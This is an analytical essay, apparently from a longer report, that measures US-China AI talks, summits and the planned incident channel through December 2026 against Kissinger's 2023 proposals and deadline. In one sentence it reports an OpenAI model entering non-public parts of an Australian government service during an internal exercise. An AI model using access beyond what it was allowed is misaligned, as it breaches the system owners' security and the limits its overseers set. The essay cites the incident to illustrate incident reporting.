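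Whether the risk of talks is acceptable depends on what the two sides disclose. An explanation of how a new weapon finds its targets would help a rival a great deal, while a list of the accidents a government worries about would give away little. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, proposes the safer kind of exchange, in which each side learns enough about what the other fears from AI, and what it is doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* goes somewhat further and proposes that government experts share research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. Sharing that research can also help a rival, because a test of whether a model can attack a power grid may show how to do it.

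Beijing has a similar fear. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

The Chinese suspicion has some basis, and Kissinger and Allison's essay does not address it. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* objects that Washington would be asking Beijing to help keep dangerous AI from spreading while enforcing export controls aimed at China itself. The 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty let the Soviet Union keep the large arsenal it already had, but China has less reason to protect a ranking in which it comes second. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that fixes it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States should be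 ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might work, but it would also confirm what Yuyuan Tantian said. Of all the objections, this one most weakens the idea of two AI superpowers jointly policing everyone else, though it matters much less for a hotline.

### The argument in 2026

Nuclear arms control has become a less encouraging model since Kissinger and Allison wrote. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In its paper, Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War approach to three nuclear peers, now that China is building up its forces. Kissinger hoped that the experience of nuclear arms control would help governments manage AI, whereas Perry World House hopes that concern about AI will revive cooperation on nuclear risks.

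The paper also answers the essay's worry about speed. It argues that the relevant speed is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, which is slow enough that an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months. This argument has some merit, since an army has to retrain people and rewrite its doctrine before it can make much use of an invention. But armed forces have already used AI tools in Ukraine and the Middle East, and some dangers can arise before an army has adapted. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the government affected has minutes to decide whether its rival attacked.

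Proposals in 2026 mostly try to prepare for that sort of moment. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) examines the dialogue and incident channel that Washington announced that September. The two measures would not slow AI or change the balance of power, and they have no means of verification or enforcement, so Lonergan calls them confidence-building measures rather than arms control. These are voluntary steps short of a treaty that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. Kissinger used "arms control" more loosely, and an exchange of information would have counted as one of his baby steps. The disagreement is partly about words, but Lonergan's narrower usage is safer because it helps readers avoid mistaking a hotline for a limit on weapons.

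*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) similarly argues that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to talk about. Brookings would postpone red lines and restrictions on releasing models until a gradual process has restored some trust. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends a standing forum informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement rather than a nuclear treaty. Under that agreement, American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Kissinger's plan included regular meetings, but its agenda ranged from Taiwan to the future of technology.

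A suggestion from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies center at China's Tsinghua University, is closer to the essay. Talks would begin with the misuse of AI by people outside government, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. This resembles the superpowers' shared interest in keeping warheads away from terrorists. It also wouldn't require either government to reveal much about its own military.

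The small groups of advisers Kissinger proposed also have an unofficial counterpart. The experts in the AsiaOne report belong to an American-Chinese dialogue whose work helps inform official discussions. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who had taken part in a track two dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Such talks therefore began well before the interview. Kissinger's proposal differed in asking the presidents to choose the advisers and review their work themselves.

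Few writers on AI talks use the interview or its figure. The title of the blog post of extracts ends with the upper limit, "we have 10 years". Vandepitte took up the "baby steps" and the five-year forecast, and Zheng Yongnian mentioned both the five-to-ten-year figure and AI negotiations in China Daily. Allison and The Strategist argue from the essay instead. Lonergan and Perry World House base their cases on Cold War history and present military risks, so their arguments don't depend on Kissinger's timeline. Godek and Elmgren argue for acting soon because the two countries need a working channel before the first crisis that requires it.

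## What the two governments had done by December 2026

Between the interview and December 2026, the American and Chinese governments held official talks on AI under two American presidents, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement limiting AI or its military uses.

### The talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023, a month after Kissinger and Allison had urged them to discuss AI there. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and resume high-level military contacts, which China had broken off after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. They did not pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, although press reports before the meeting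 had suggested they would. Dong saw a resemblance between what they agreed and Kissinger's appeal, but this does not show that Kissinger influenced them.

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology. The delegations issued no joint statement, and there was no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

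Biden and Xi got further at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and to develop military AI prudently. This was a bigger step for China than for the United States, which had made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022. But the statement is not a treaty, and neither government can check whether the other is complying. It also does little about the unchecked machine advice Kissinger described to Koppel, since a president who followed such advice would still be making a human decision.

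### The summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and dealt mostly with trade. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to new government talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that few details had come out by July. Both governments had become more worried since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

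The new talks began in September as part of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The ministry evidently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials meeting in New York had discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

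Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump had lowered expectations by saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

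*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that there was no formal AI agreement. American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met. CNN concluded that the summit had produced "little substance" on AI (quoted in Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026).

The governments described the agreement slightly differently, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text kept the term AI and gave the date as "in November 2026". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the new name, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

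Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the incident channel would let each side quickly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it, which incidents count or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. If a Chinese model did the same to an American service, Washington might well take it for espionage. The channel would help only if Beijing knew what had happened and thought it worth reporting.

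### Whether the November round took place

The presidents discussed AI in November, but it is less clear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). On the same day Bessent said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The promised "next exchange" may always have meant the Shenzhen meeting. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted it that way in September.

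Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they both favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, as reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also spoke there that day against global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

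The next day, Bessent described a firmer result. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports this as one of the main achievements Bessent claimed for the trip.

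The agreement Bessent described would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons if both governments confirm it. But his two phrases differ in scope, since the second leaves minor military actions to machines. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement. For now, the only evidence of the agreement is one American official's account. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen.

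### The record against Kissinger's list

Kissinger's proposals in the interview are a fair standard for judging the two governments, because the proposals were modest and he put them in a rough order. The table separates limits on the use of AI from limits on the technology, since the governments have treated the two kinds of limits very differently.

| Kissinger's proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Status |
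|---|---|---|
| The presidents meet once or preferably twice a year | At least one meeting every year since 2023, and three in 2026 | Done |
| Each president appoints a small group of advisers, who meet often | An official dialogue, so far attached to trade talks and summits, with no announced members | Partly done |
| The governments tell each other what their newest technology can do | A planned channel for incidents and an American hope of comparing test methods, with nothing announced on military capabilities | Partly done |
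| Limits on the military use of AI | The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and Bessent's account of a wider one, both without verification | Partly done |
| Limits on AI weapons or on the development of AI | No agreement | Absent |

The meetings between the presidents are the one clear success, and their fourth of 2026 is due in Miami in mid-December. But Kissinger wanted the presidents to begin with the danger of destroying humanity. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), they had an hour in Shenzhen, and Trump raised farm exports, Iran and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz in his opening remarks.

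Because the dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, it involves Bessent, who has the influence with the president that Kissinger wanted the advisers to have. But a dispute over tariffs could also disrupt work on AI safety. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, Ng reports, and if it collapses, the AI talks may stop too. Kissinger's advisers would have answered directly to the presidents and might have kept meeting during such a dispute.

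Calling the exchange about capabilities "partly done" is generous. An alert after an accident reveals something about a system, but much less than Kissinger meant the "controllable material" to reveal. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not list the comparison of test methods that Bessent expected. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, which may be as much as either government will accept for now.

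### Where the deadline stands

Five years from the article's publication on 17 May 2023 is May 2028, and ten years is May 2033. By early December 2026, a little over three and a half years had passed, or about 70% of the five-year period and 35% of the ten-year period. The two governments had about 17 months left under the shorter estimate and almost six and a half years under the longer one.

Kissinger's deadline is hard to prove right or wrong because the range is wide and neither he nor the magazine said what would count as getting along. If the hug and the compliments in Shenzhen count, the two countries were getting along years before the deadline. But the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days earlier, and Xi again warned Trump over Taiwan.

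The five-to-ten-year figure also marks the time after which an accommodation may come too late, and that time could run out without any visible event. If 2033 passes without a war, some will say that the talks worked and others that there was never much danger. A war over Taiwan in 2030, fought for reasons that have little to do with AI, would make the figure look right by coincidence. Better evidence would be a crisis in which AI clearly shortened the time for decisions, or a discovery that AI had exposed weapons one side thought were hidden, though governments would probably keep both secret.

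Kissinger's forecast that AI would become more dangerous "within five years" is easier to check than his political deadline, and events so far support it. Mythos alarmed both governments less than three years after the interview. In November 2026 Bessent said cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. But even if the forecast proves correct, that would not show that the deadline was right.

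### Two readings of the record

On a hopeful reading, the two governments have started as Kissinger asked, with talks before limits. They now have a dialogue, a planned incident channel and a habit of meeting. Analysts cited by CBS News said the working groups set up in Washington could stop disputes from escalating. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control attaché in Beijing, told an Asia Society event that the United States needs to keep talking to see where China is going with AI. Kissinger had valued arms control negotiations for much the same reason.

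Chow reports that Chu also mentioned learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it can only confirm Beijing's suspicions about the talks. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" on AI.

On a pessimistic reading, all this restrains nothing. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments are also forming rival groups of countries, according to a CNN report posted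 on Slashdot. More than two dozen countries have joined Trump's Pax Silica, an alliance meant to reduce reliance on China for AI supplies, and 29 have joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that Xi launched in July 2026.

The pessimists describe the race correctly, but Kissinger did not say it had to end before the two governments could talk. By his standards, the slow pace of the talks is a more serious complaint. The next official dialogue on AI came two years and four months after the Geneva talks, which is almost half of his shorter deadline of five years.
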